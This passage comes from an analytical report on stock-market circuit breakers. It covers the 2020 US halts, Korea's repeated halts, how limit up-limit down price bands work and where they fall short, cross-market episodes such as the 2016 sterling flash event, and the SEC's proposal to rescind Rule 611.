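The group's case against a magnet effect is weaker. It argued that the index kept falling after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to 7% or 13%, but a magnet effect would occur before a trigger. On the first three dates, the news had arrived overnight and the market opened close to the threshold, leaving little movement toward it to study. The events of 11 March are better evidence, because the index fell 6.07% and then rose. That day shows that a market nearing the threshold does not always reach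 it, but a weaker magnet effect could still exist.

The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, studied the same four halts using detailed records of trades and quotes. Its press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, reports that returns steadied, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts. Traders also tended to hold back from aggressive orders just before a halt, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. But market makers were more reluctant to quote after these halts than after pauses in single shares. Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, reports that the study also found wider spreads after the market-wide halts, a finding the press release omits.

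The study's largest weakness is that it has no counterfactual. It compares conditions before and after each halt, but halts begin at extreme moments, which tend to pass anyway. The researchers also compared companies at the bottom of the S&P 500 with companies just outside it. This comparison can show whether index membership matters, but not whether the halt does, because the halt stopped trading in both groups. The federation's members also run the circuit breakers that the study evaluates.

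*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to measure the effect better with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with that in a comparison group. It finds that volatility and spreads increased immediately after reopening, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. This is roughly what Greenwald and Stein would expect, though it came with a few turbulent minutes. The comparison still cannot include US shares that kept trading during the halts, because there were none.

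Hui Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as the S&P 500 approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Some of the exchanges' data support him. For most groups of securities, the quantities on offer at the best prices in the minutes before the 18 March halt were similar to those in January. A trigger based on price alone cannot distinguish a market that has lost its buyers from one that is still functioning and reacting to terrible news.

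### Korea's repeated halts, 2024–2026

The S&P 500 has had other bad periods without a halt. On 7 April 2025, during a sell-off over tariffs, it dropped below 5,000, nearly 19% under its February peak. tastylive's *Stock market circuit breakers explained* (2025) notes that the futures had still not reached the 7% threshold. The rule measures each day's fall separately, so a decline spread over weeks does not by itself trigger a halt.

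South Korea has had far more halts. Its rule stops trading for 20 minutes when KOSPI, the main share index, has been down more than 8% for a minute, with further triggers at 15% and 20%. On 5 August 2024, when Japan's Nikkei index also fell by more than 7%, the rule halted Korean trading at about 2:14 p.m. According to Daum's *Black Monday Strikes* (2024), it was only the sixth KOSPI halt ever. Asia News Network's *Asian, Korean shares tank as global rout continue* reported that the fall deepened to more than 10% as soon as trading resumed. Share index futures rebounded by 5% the next morning, so the fall may have gone too far. If it did, 20 minutes was not enough to bring in the buyers who came a day later.

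In 2026, the breaker had tripped ten times by 6 November, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The tenth halt came three minutes after the opening, following heavy losses on Wall Street. Others followed fighting in the Middle East or doubts about spending on artificial intelligence. On 15 October the index closed 7.57% down, a slightly smaller loss than the one that had triggered that day's halt. Such reports record when the halts happened and where prices went next, which is not enough to judge whether the halts helped.

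Korea also has a milder rule aimed at trading programs, called the sidecar. It suspends program sell orders for five minutes when index futures have been down more than 5% for at least a minute (Han, 2026, *Sell-side sidecar activated on Kospi after index futures post steep fall*). On 7 July 2026, the exchange used the sidecar at 10:23 a.m. but still had to halt the whole market at 1:51 p.m. (India Infoline, 2026, *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker*). Programs may have accounted for only part of the selling, or they may have resumed selling when the five minutes ended.

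### Threshold, length and reopening

| Breaker | First halt | Next halt | What followed the first halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 350 points (4.5%), 30 minutes | 550 points (about 7%), closed for the day | Second trigger 24 minutes after reopening |
| China, January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | 7%, closed for the day | Second trigger 7 minutes after reopening on 4 January |
| US, March 2020 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | Further falls, but no second halt |

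The US breaker of 2020 worked in the modest sense that it stopped trading cleanly and did no obvious lasting harm. The first pause lasted 15 minutes in both the US and China, so its length cannot explain why China's breaker did worse. After the pause in China, a further fall of two percentage points closed the market for the rest of the day. In the US, a further fall of six points would have triggered another short pause, and a fall of 13 points would have closed the market. The US breaker of 1997 had much the same design as China's and a similar result. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the narrow gap between stages from the effect of the closure, but the model by Chen and his co-authors gives reasons to avoid both.

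The first threshold also has to suit the market. Chen advises setting it relative to how much prices normally move on news, which means a wider threshold in China than in the United States, but China chose a narrower one. Korea's 8% threshold is wider than the US one and still tripped ten times in a year, so a price move that is rare in one market may be fairly common in another.

A regulator could also trigger halts by high volatility instead of a price level. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a mathematical study, finds that this would weaken the magnet effect. But traders would find such halts harder to anticipate, and the US exchanges kept their price-based rule partly because firms had come to value its simplicity and certainty.

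How a market reopens matters because a pause can bring in buyers only if they can place orders. Most US exchanges accept new orders during the halt and reopen each share with an auction. Korea Exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market* states that traders can only cancel orders during the 20-minute halt. New bids have to wait for the 10-minute auction afterwards, so the order book can only get thinner during the halt.

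The March 2020 halts also allow a comparison of two kinds of reopening auction. Some US exchanges limited how far a fund's reopening price could move, and extended the auction if orders would have matched outside that limit. Nasdaq did not do this at the time. Funds without the limit were more likely to need another pause within half an hour, although the two groups were listed on different exchanges and may have differed in other ways. Nasdaq has since adopted the same method.

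## Price bands for single stocks

A market-wide halt is triggered by a fall in the index, so it doesn't protect a single stock that collapses while the index barely moves. The exchanges therefore first responded to the Flash Crash by adopting a circuit breaker for each stock. From 10 June 2010, if a stock in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, the exchange that listed it paused trading for at least five minutes and then reopened the stock with an auction. The rule covered other large companies and some funds from September 2010, and the remaining stocks from June 2011.

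These breakers reacted to completed trades. Suppose a stock trades at $50 and somebody enters a sell order with an extra zero in the share count. The order uses up the bids, and its last 100 shares sell at $44. That one trade is 12% below the earlier price, so trading stops for five minutes, even though the next buyer might have paid $50. The breaker also acts too late to prevent the bad trade, which the exchange may then have to cancel. Clearly erroneous trades set off halts throughout the life of these breakers, according to *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* by SEC staff economists Moise and Flaherty (2017).

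### How limit up-limit down works

In April 2011 the exchanges and FINRA proposed a replacement, the limit up-limit down plan (LULD). The SEC approved it as a pilot in May 2012, the exchanges phased it in between April 2013 and May 2014, and the SEC made it permanent in April 2019. LULD gives each stock a price band, with moving upper and lower limits outside which it may not trade, so it would have prevented the trade at $44.

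The two data processors that combine prices from all the exchanges calculate the bands. They start from a reference price, the mean price of all eligible trades in the previous five minutes. They replace the reference only when the new mean is at least 1% away from it, and only after the old one has applied for 30 seconds. The upper and lower limits are then

band = reference price × (1 ± *p*).

For shares above $3, *p* is 5% in Tier 1 and 10% in Tier 2. Tier 1 contains the S&P 500, the Russell 1000 (an index of large US companies) and the more heavily traded funds, and Tier 2 contains almost everything else. Shares at $3 or less have wider bands. The Tier 1 percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

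The exchanges and FINRA run the plan through a committee, whose example is a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25. The band extends 5 percent on either side of that price, from $23.75 to $26.25. The table shows the four cases from the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), plus a normal quote.

| Best bid | Best ask | State | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.98 | $25.00 | Normal | Trading continues |
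| $23.50 | $23.75 | Limit state | The ask is at the lower limit, and a 15-second clock starts |
| $26.25 | $26.75 | Limit state | The bid is at the upper limit, and a 15-second clock starts |
| $23.50 | $26.00 | Straddle state | Nobody can sell at the bid, and no clock starts |
| $26.00 | $26.75 | Straddle state | Nobody can buy at the ask, and no clock starts |

In the second row, sellers are offering the stock at the lowest price the plan allows. The bid of $23.50 is visible but marked as non-executable. Buyers can end the limit state by buying all the shares offered at $23.75, and sellers can end it by cancelling their offers. If neither happens within 15 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading in the stock on all markets for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction. The auction price becomes the new reference price, so the stock can reopen well outside the old band.

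The two stages suit different problems. If buyers are missing only for a moment, 15 seconds gives trading programs time to respond to the low price. If the stock still has no buyers at $23.75 after that, bad news may have made it worth less, and an auction can set a new price.

A straddle state has no time limit. The listing exchange may end one by declaring a pause, but Moise and Flaherty found no case in which an exchange had done so. In 78 trading days in 2014, more than 4,000 straddle states in Tier 2 lasted over half an hour. The committee considers straddle states much less important than limit states because they only indicate wide quotes. That is probably right for most of them, but a trader willing to sell at $23.50 still cannot do so.

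The band restrains the speed of a fall more than its size. Suppose that a stock trades at a steady rate and loses *r*% a minute. The five-minute mean is then roughly the price of two and a half minutes ago, which is about 2.5*r*% above the current price. The 1% rule can leave the reference about one point higher still. The stock therefore stays inside a 5% band as long as

2.5*r* + 1 < 5,

which means *r* has to be below about 1.6. At that speed a stock loses nearly 8% every five minutes without ever entering a limit state. In a real crash trading usually speeds up, and since each trade has the same weight in the mean, the reference follows the price down even sooner.

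The E-mini lost about 3% in its worst four minutes on 6 May 2010, and a share that fell only that fast would probably not have triggered an LULD pause. LULD is meant for sudden gaps, such as a share dropping from $40 to a penny. The market-wide circuit breaker is meant for slower falls across the whole market.

### Bad reference prices and 24 August 2015

A price band can cause harm if it is set around the wrong reference price. At the start of the day, the processors have no recent trades to average, so they use the price from the opening auction. In the plan's first years, if a stock opened without a trade, they used the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. In a thinly traded stock, those quotes can be far apart.

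Suppose a Tier 2 stock closed at $30 yesterday and is still worth $30, but the only quotes this morning are a bid of $10 and an ask of $34. The bands would be centered on the midpoint, $22. At that time, the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading, so the stock could trade only between $17.60 and $26.40, and nobody could trade at the fair price. Buyers trying to reach $30 would bid the stock up to $26.40, which would start a limit state and probably a pause.

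On 24 August 2015, heavy selling around the opening led to more than a thousand trading pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Arbitrage firms struggle to keep such a fund's price in line with the shares it holds when some of those shares stop trading, because they can neither value the whole basket nor hedge with it. Moise cites that day in *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis* as an example of how halts in individual shares may disrupt arbitrage. A pause in the shares may therefore drive away firms that would normally buy the fund.

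Reopening also went badly. Under the rules at the time, the listing exchange could extend a pause by another five minutes if it could not reopen the stock. After that, other venues could resume trading even if no auction had set a new price.

The exchanges proposed repairs to both procedures in 2016, and the SEC approved them. If a stock opens without a trade, the reference price is now normally the previous day's close, which in the example above would be $30. The second repair changed the reopening process. For instance, if the listing exchange cannot reopen a stock because of a technical fault, the next reference price is the price limit the stock had reached before the pause, which gives other venues a recent price to start from.

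Price bands still depend on good data after both repairs. Moise and Flaherty note that the exchanges attributed some limit states and pauses to problems distributing quotes from other exchanges. An error in the inputs to a market-wide band affects the whole market, while an error in one trading firm's safeguard would not.

### Fewer pauses in large stocks, many more in small ones

Moise and Flaherty compared four months under the old circuit breakers, from December 2012 to April 2013, with two periods under LULD. Only Tier 1 had bands in the first period, from June to August 2013, and both tiers had them in the second, from May to August 2014.

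| Daily average | Old breakers | LULD, Tier 1 only | LULD, both tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, Tier 1 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Pauses, Tier 2 | 0.49 | – | 29.19 |
| Cancelled trades, Tier 1 | 152 | 114 | 160 |
| Cancelled trades, Tier 2 | 110 | 67 | 120 |

The plan worked as intended in large stocks, where pauses roughly halved and most limit states ended within five seconds. In small stocks, pauses became about 60 times as common. Moise and Flaherty suggest two explanations for the increase: the bad opening prices and bands that were narrower than the old triggers.

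They also counted cancelled trades, as a rough measure of clearly erroneous ones, and concluded that LULD had not reduced them. That is disappointing for a rule that forbids trades far from the current price, but the measure is poor. The data do not show why a trade was cancelled, and for some higher-priced stocks the bands were wider than the limits at which exchanges cancel trades. Cancellations in Tier 2 did fall by about an eighth as a share of all trades.

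The middle period shows that before-and-after comparisons can prove little about the bands. Cancellations fell by a quarter in Tier 1 after the bands arrived, but they fell by nearly two-fifths in Tier 2, which had no bands yet. Something else must have changed in 2013, and it could account for the whole improvement in Tier 1.

Moise and Flaherty cite a study by Brogaard and Roshak of US markets from 2009 to 2012, which found that the first single-stock circuit breakers reduced extreme price moves but made prices slower to reflect information.

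### What a count of pauses can show

The plan now pauses trading far more often than the market-wide breaker has ever halted it. In 2025 the exchanges recorded 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses a trading day and one for every nine limit states. About 65% of the pauses were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more, which made up 41% of all the securities.

The rule's design caused some of the 10,763 pauses, though others probably did avert small crashes. In 2014 the exchanges doubled the bands at the opening and halved them at 9:45 a.m. A stock with a reference price of $106 had a lower limit of $95.40 just before 9:45 and $100.70 just after. If sellers were offering it at $98, their offer was then outside the band even though no price had moved. In the summer of 2014, 36% of all Tier 2 pauses came in the five minutes after 9:45. The exchanges stopped doubling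 the bands at the opening in February 2020.

The count of limit states is no steadier. Moise and Flaherty's figures work out at about 12,300 limit states a day in 2014, compared with 389 in 2025, yet daily pauses rose from 29 to 43. The repair to the opening reference price probably explains part of the fall, and the exchanges may also have changed how they record limit states. These changes are poor evidence that the market became 30 times safer or 50% more dangerous.

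Year-to-year changes are also hard to interpret. Pauses rose by 22.5% in 2025. The committee reports that average quote volatility rose in most groups of securities, but fell by 1% in Tier 2 company shares, where most pauses occur. The committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment. Its members are the organisations that run the plan, and its report does not estimate what would have happened without the plan.

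A count of pauses also leaves out the bad trades that the bands prevent without a pause, which may be their most useful effect. If a faulty sell order stops at the lower limit and meets a buyer there two seconds later, trading doesn't pause, and nobody can count the trades at a penny that the rule prevented. The count also treats a pause in a large company that thousands of funds hold the same as a pause in one that hardly anyone trades.

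### Prices usually come back after a pause

Another approach is to look at where the price goes next. If it stays near its new level, the move was probably a response to news. If it returns, buyers or sellers were probably missing for a while.

Moise applied this test to January–April 2020, which includes the crash at the start of the pandemic. Prices returned towards their earlier level on 76% of 311 security-days in Tier 1 and 79% of 2,539 in Tier 2, where a security-day is one security on one day with a halt. In their earlier study, Moise and Flaherty found much the same for Tier 1 in 2014. In Tier 2 that year, more than half the pauses followed a minute in which less than $1,000 of the stock had traded, and nearly all the others ended in a reversal.

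Moise takes these reversals as a sign that the plan is not working as designed, since the 15-second limit state was meant to deal with a lack of buyers and the pause with news. She recommends a longer limit state for Tier 2. But a pause also protects sellers when it keeps them from selling at a price that soon recovers, even if it was not designed to do that. The reversals are good evidence that most pauses interrupt a temporary shortage of buyers, but weak evidence that the pauses end it.

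Some sudden price moves in London did not lead to a halt. In *How do participants behave during Flash events?*, Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues (2018) at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, collected 40 such moves from 2014 and 2015. They included only cases where the price recovered at least half of its move within 30 minutes, so the sample shows that prices can recover without a halt, but not how often they do.

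Moise also found that spreads were wider after halts, and that prices in small stocks became less efficient. She compared halted stocks with stocks that entered a limit or straddle state but did not halt. This is better than comparing them with the whole market, since both groups had reached the edge of their bands. But the halted stocks had failed to attract a buyer in 15 seconds, so they were probably in worse condition to begin with. She concludes in her slides that circuit breakers prevented market crashes during the pandemic, but she did not test that claim.

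She found that the price of the index fund SPY made larger sudden jumps on days with more halts among S&P 500 shares. The estimated effect of each halt drops from 0.53 to 0.16 when she controls for the VIX, an index of expected volatility. Expected volatility therefore explains much of the connection, though perhaps not all.

By contrast, the Keynes Fund, which supports economic research at Cambridge, reports evidence that halts on the London Stock Exchange help to stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other stocks. The researchers first wanted to measure the effect on the halted stock, but found no way to separate it from the effect of whatever had caused the halt. Both results may be right, because an investment fund's price depends on the prices of the shares it holds far more than one company's stock price depends on another's.

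### Who buys and who sells before a halt

London's circuit breakers are simpler than LULD. The exchange halts trading in a FTSE 100 stock when the next trade would be more than 3% away from the last trade price or more than 8% from the last auction price. The halt lasts five minutes and ends with an auction. Like CME's Stop Logic, the system checks a trade before completing it.

These breakers tripped 20,349 times between January 2014 and June 2015. The FCA's *Catching a falling knife* (2017) examined 51 halts that followed sharp falls in the shares of larger companies, excluding those caused by news. Its data identified the firm behind each order. HFT firms as a group bought while the price fell and kept buying after trading resumed. Large investment banks did most of the selling, although some of it may have been for clients, including other HFT firms. Spreads widened around the halt and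 soon returned to normal.

Aquilina and colleagues found a less flattering pattern for HFT firms in the 40 moves that did not cause a halt. HFT firms traded against the move at first and then joined it. They shifted their waiting orders away from the best prices, and in moves lasting less than a second they cancelled their best-priced orders until the pressure had eased. Banks again did most of the aggressive trading. HFT firms made an average profit of £2,200 per event, though the median was £98.

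The halts may have caused the difference, because a firm that expects an auction within minutes takes less risk by buying while the price is falling. But this is only a guess, since the two samples contain different kinds of event and the second includes price rises as well as falls.

*Beyond Circuit Breakers*, by Kemler, Nasrallah and Veryzhenko, examines 125 halts on Euronext Paris in 2016, 83 of which followed price rises. It reports that HFT firms were net sellers in the five minutes before halts in falling stocks, unlike those in the FCA's sample. However, its figures show HFT firms, banks and all other traders as net sellers in the same five minutes. Every sale needs a buyer, so the measure probably does not count both sides of every trade. Until that is clear, the FCA's finding deserves more weight.

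### Could the order book give an earlier warning?

Critics often complain that circuit breakers respond only to price, which moves after the trouble has started. Kemler and colleagues tested whether a machine-learning model could predict a halt from traders' behaviour beforehand. The model received figures for each of the three groups of traders, such as the number of changed orders, the share of orders cancelled and the ratio of buy to sell orders.

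The paper's best-known result is a recall of 82.59%, meaning the model recognised about five in six of the halts. Precision, the share of alarms that really preceded a halt, matters at least as much to an exchange, but the paper describes the model's precision as only moderate.

A rough calculation shows why. With 50 ten-minute periods a day and 250 trading days, 100 stocks have 1.25 million periods a year. If 125 of those periods end in a halt, and the model catches 103 but raises a false alarm in just 1% of the others, it produces about 12,500 false alarms a year, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. An exchange that paused trading at every alarm would do so about 50 times a day across these stocks.

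The order book evidently contains some information about coming halts, but a model like this would be safer for alerting staff than for triggering halts automatically. A trigger based on orders would also be easier to spoof than one based on trades. LULD already has some of this weakness, since quotes alone can start a limit state. The 15-second wait limits the damage, because a false offer at the lower limit has to stay there while anyone may accept it.

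Moise proposes a more modest change, setting the width of each band according to how much the stock normally moves. At present, two Tier 2 stocks at $20 have the same 10% band even if one is usually five times as volatile as the other. Trading in the more volatile stock will therefore pause more often, even if its price moves are no more abnormal than the other's.

### Bands for overnight trading

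LULD applies only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Eastern time. US exchanges plan to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, in December 2026, and some private trading systems already operate at night. The committee reported in May 2026 that it would soon submit a proposal for price bands that would apply between 9:00 p.m. and 4:00 a.m.

The daytime method does not transfer easily to overnight trading. A five-minute mean price is a good reference for a stock that trades thousands of times in five minutes, but at 3:00 a.m. it may rest on one small trade, or on none. Similar conditions produced bad reference prices at the opening. Narrow bands would then cause many needless pauses, and a pause brings in few new buyers when most of them are asleep. Wider bands would avoid those pauses, but they would also let a faulty order move the price further when the fewest people are there to notice.

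## Rules that stop at the edge of one market

An LULD pause stops trading in a stock on every US exchange at once, but many halts stop only one of the markets where investors can trade the same risk. An investor who wants to own fewer US stocks can sell index futures, units in an index fund, or the shares themselves. If only the futures exchange halts, the investor can still sell in the other two markets. A halt's success therefore depends partly on its coverage, meaning how many of the linked markets it stops at once.

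### When only the future halts

A trading halt in one market pushes some of its sellers into other markets. Market makers there also lose a price they use to set their quotes and a place to hedge, so they may offer to buy less just as more selling arrives.

Suppose a futures contract, a fund and a basket of shares all follow an index that stands at 100. In this invented example, buyers take 1,000 units of the futures contract and 500 units each of the fund and the basket for every point the index falls. Sellers arrive with 4,000 units, half of them futures contracts, and arbitrage keeps the three prices together. If all three markets are open, the index falls by two points.

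Now the future halts. If *m* is the fraction of its sellers who move to the fund or the basket, and *k* is the fraction of the usual bids that remain there, then

fall = (2,000 + 2,000*m*) / 1,000*k* = 2(1 + *m*)/*k*.

| Future | *m* | *k* | Fall in fund and basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | – | – | 2 points |
| Halted, sellers wait | 0 | 1 | 2 points |
| Halted, sellers move | 1 | 1 | 4 points |
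| Halted, sellers wait, half the bids leave | 0 | 0.5 | 4 points |
| Halted, sellers move, half the bids leave | 1 | 0.5 | 8 points |

The halt does not harm the other markets if the sellers wait and the market makers stay. It could help them if the pause brings in new buyers, which would raise *k* above 1.

Trouble can also start in the shares a fund holds, as it may have done on 24 August 2015. One or two halted shares do little harm to a fund's pricing, but IDC, which represents the directors of US funds, warns that the harm is greater when many are halted at once. Suppose a fund holds 100 stocks in equal amounts, and the value of each halted stock is uncertain by up to 5%. Two halted stocks make the fund's value uncertain by at most 0.1%, but 40 make it uncertain by up to 2%, and market makers in the fund have to widen their quotes accordingly.

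### The NYSE slowdowns of 6 May 2010

In 2010, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own safeguard, called liquidity replenishment points. When a stock's price moved too far too quickly, the exchange slowed trading so that new orders could arrive. According to Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash*, no other exchange had such a system, so the same stocks kept trading at full speed elsewhere.

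According to CME Group, the NYSE slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 p.m. Eastern time, 24 seconds after the E-mini's low, then in Accenture at 2:46:10 and 3M at 2:50:36. All three stocks kept falling, which CME links to orders moving to exchanges that may have had fewer buyers. CME has an interest in this account because it draws attention away from the futures market. The stocks were also falling before the NYSE slowed trading in them, so the times alone do not show that the slowdowns made anything worse.

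The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) included the idea that the NYSE's slowdowns deepened the fall as one of six working hypotheses. Four months later, the agencies concluded in their final report that the slowdowns had not played a dominant role. Market makers had pulled back on every exchange, which would explain the missing bids even without the slowdowns. The episode is good evidence that a safeguard on one exchange can fail to protect a stock that trades on many, though it only weakly supports the claim that the safeguard made the fall worse.

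### Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014

The market for US government bonds had a wider gap in coverage. The exchange for Treasury futures had circuit breakers, but the electronic platforms for trading the bonds themselves had none. Staff of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed, the SEC and the CFTC examined this market in a joint report, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015).

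At 9:33 a.m. the yield on the ten-year bond was 2.02%. Six minutes later it was 1.86%, and five minutes after that it had risen back to 1.99%. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so a burst of buying had raised the price by roughly 1.4% before selling reversed most of the gain. Weak retail sales figures had lowered yields an hour earlier, but no news arrived at 9:33.

Trading volume was six to ten times its usual level, while the quantity in the order book was about a fifth of normal. Banks widened their spreads and for a time offered few or no bonds. Principal trading firms, which include HFT firms, kept their spreads narrow but cut the quantities they quoted.

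The agencies found no single cause. They noticed that a few firms had cancelled large numbers of futures orders far from the market price, which briefly slowed the exchange's computers. Firms also traded with themselves unusually often, probably because each ran several programs at once. These self-trades made up 14.9% of volume in the ten-year bond while its price was rising, compared with 5.6% on other days. Nobody has established whether either pattern moved the price.

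The gap in coverage did no harm that morning because the futures never halted. Bond and futures prices stayed closely linked, trading continued without jumps, and no platform had to cancel a trade. If futures trading had halted, buyers could have moved to bond platforms that were already short of sellers. In December 2014 CME introduced price limits for some interest rate futures. The bond platforms still had no circuit breakers when the report appeared the following July, so the new limits made it more likely that futures would halt while bonds kept trading.

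Supervision had similar gaps. The CFTC oversaw the futures, while the SEC, the Treasury and the bank regulators each oversaw parts of the bond market. The five agencies acknowledged that this often left each regulator with only a partial view, and planned a standing agreement to share confidential data.

### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Two years later, futures did halt while the main market kept trading. Shortly after midnight in London, early in the Asian day, the pound fell by nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds. It recovered most of the loss within ten minutes, according to *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018). The most detailed account is *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks.

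The table compares CME's sterling futures with the spot market, where traders exchange the currencies themselves. The spot prices come from Thomson Reuters Matching, a platform used mainly by dealers.

| UK time | CME future | Spot price of £1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | Open | $1.2600 |
| 00:07:15 | Fast price move triggers a 10-second pause | $1.24 |
| 00:07:29 | Hits its lower limit of $1.2217 | Falling |
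| 00:07:34 | Cannot trade below the limit | $1.20, and bids run out on several platforms |
| 00:07:41 | Cannot trade below the limit | $1.1491 |
| 00:09:29 | Two-minute halt begins | Volatile |
| 00:11:57 | Second 10-second pause | Volatile |

Just under five minutes passed between the start of the first pause and the end of the last. CME stopped futures trading for 140 seconds of that time. For another 120 seconds, the future could trade, but not below its limit, while the spot price was at times far lower.

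The spot market fell in an orderly way until the first pause. Spreads then widened sharply, and prices began to jump between trades. The BIS says the pause's effect cannot be separated from that of the large price moves just before it. Banks that deal in currency options also often have to sell more sterling as it falls, to keep their risk steady. Data from 12 banks suggest that this hedging and clients' stop-loss orders could have required up to £3.5 billion of sales, more than the £2 billion or so that traded on CME and Reuters in those ten minutes. This selling pressure was greatest as the pound passed $1.24, the price at which CME paused.

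The BIS says only that the halts may have amplified the disorder. This is plausible even though CME normally handles only 5–10% of sterling trading, because some automated market makers in the spot market take prices from CME and hedge there. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* concludes that banks and other dealers made the fall worse by leaving the market. Both explanations could be right, since the missing futures price may have been one reason they left. But the fall also came at a quiet hour, when some firms had less experienced staff with lower risk limits on duty.

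For the same reason, the calmer Treasury episode does not prove that markets do better without halts. It happened during one of the busiest parts of the trading day, when far more traders were available to take the other side of a trade.

A common halt for spot currencies would be hard to organise because they trade on sixty or seventy platforms, and the two main ones had no circuit breakers in 2016. The BIS report instead contributed to a code of conduct for currency traders, which covers controls that help trading programs cope when prices from a public venue disappear. These controls reduce the loss of bids when a halt occurs elsewhere, but they do not stop sellers from moving to markets that are still open.

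### One plan in the US, separate halts in Europe

US stock exchanges have closed the gap that existed between them in 2010. The first single-stock circuit breakers were separate exchange rules with the same content. The Federal Register's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Trading Pauses* (2010) lists twelve exchanges whose rules the SEC approved together. LULD replaced these rules with one joint plan. Once the SEC approves such a plan, every exchange in it must follow the terms and enforce them on its members, so the same bands and pauses apply everywhere.

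The plan covers shares and exchange-traded funds, but not futures. A market-wide halt extends to futures only because CME has a matching rule, which its staff had to apply by hand in March 2020.

European Union law leaves more to each exchange. The main trading directive, MiFID II, requires an exchange to be able to halt or limit trading when prices move sharply on its own market or a related one, but the exchange sets its own thresholds. If it is an important market for the security, it must also have a way to notify its national authority, so that the authorities can coordinate a wider response. But the pound hit its low 26 seconds after CME's first pause, so a response that officials must first coordinate would often come too late.

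Member states had to write an amendment to the directive into national law by 29 September 2025. It requires exchanges to publish the principles behind their thresholds, and ESMA, the EU's markets authority, to draft standards on those principles. The amendment did not create a common price band or make one exchange's halt binding on the rest. Separate halts at least keep one exchange's bad reference price from stopping trading everywhere.

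### The proposal to rescind Rule 611

US exchanges also have to take account of each other's prices in ordinary trading. Rule 611, which the SEC adopted in 2005, requires trading venues to have procedures to prevent trade-throughs, which are purchases above the lowest offer on another exchange or sales below the highest bid there. If buyers bid $49.90 on one exchange and $49.50 on another, the second exchange generally cannot fill a sell order at $49.50 while the better bid is available.

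On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the trade-through rule. WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) describes the proposal as one of the most significant potential changes to US share trading in two decades. The proposal would also end Rule 610(e), which requires exchanges to prevent locked and crossed markets, in which a bid on one exchange equals or exceeds an offer on another.

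SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued in the agency's press release (2026) that dropping the trade-through rule would make the market simpler and reduce costs. He had dissented from the rule more than two decades ago, as National Law Review's *The SEC is Through with the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) recalls. According to Mondaq, the SEC now considers markets automated and connected enough to do without it. Under the rule, only price counts. A fund that wants to sell 10,000 shares in one market may first have to accept a bid for 100 shares at a cent more in another, which reveals that a large sale is coming.

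Jones Day's *From Rigid Routing to Best Execution* (2026) notes that rescinding Rule 611 would remove a traditional backstop and leave investors to rely on competition and brokers' duty of best execution. That duty requires a broker to take reasonable care to get customers a good price, whereas Rule 611 is meant to block trades at bad prices before they happen. Investors who post the best bid would also lose the assurance that sellers will reach them first. If fewer of them post bids as a result, order books will be thinner in a crash. The size of this loss depends on whether programs looking for the best price would find those bids anyway, as they usually would on a calm day.

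Rule 611 is a weaker safeguard in a crisis than its wording suggests. It protects only quotes that traders can reach automatically, so the NYSE's quotes lost protection in stocks where it had slowed trading. The rule's self-help exception also lets an exchange ignore a venue whose systems are failing, and exchanges used it against NYSE Arca on 6 May 2010. Menkveld and Yueshen found evidence that share prices on different exchanges stopped matching while the rule was in force.

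LULD has its own joint plan, so its bands could continue without Rule 611, but they are much looser. For a large stock with a reference price of $50, the band allows a sale at $47.50 even if another exchange has a bid of $49.90. Crossed markets could also interfere with the pauses, because a limit state does not begin while the best bid and offer cross. Arbitrage firms normally remove such crosses almost at once, but they may not be trading in a crisis.

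The proposal does not cover share options, which would keep trade-through protection under a separate plan, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026). Options market makers hedge by trading the underlying shares, so the two markets are linked but would follow different rules.

Comments on the proposal to rescind Rule 611 were due by 17 August 2026, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). The rule stays in force unless the SEC votes again to adopt the change.

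## Duties to keep quoting in stressed markets

Halts and price bands restrict when shares may trade and at what price, but they do not make anyone buy. An affirmative obligation is meant to keep buyers in the market by requiring market makers to continue offering to buy and sell, even when they would rather stop.

Specialists on the old trading floors had a duty to keep quoting in stressed markets, in exchange for trading advantages. Many of the firms that have taken over their work have made no such commitment. Kirilenko and colleagues call this work "intraday intermediation" because "market making" has come to imply duties to quote on both sides, serve customers and keep the market orderly.

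### Why too few firms stand ready

A market maker pays for capital, computers and staff every day, even when hardly anyone needs its services. *Liquidity and Market Crashes* (Huang and Wang, 2008) shows how this cost can produce a crash without any bad news. In the paper's model, every investor who needs to sell has a counterpart who needs to buy, so if they all came to the market, they could trade at an unchanged price. But entering the market costs money, and more sellers than buyers find that cost worth paying, so the price falls.

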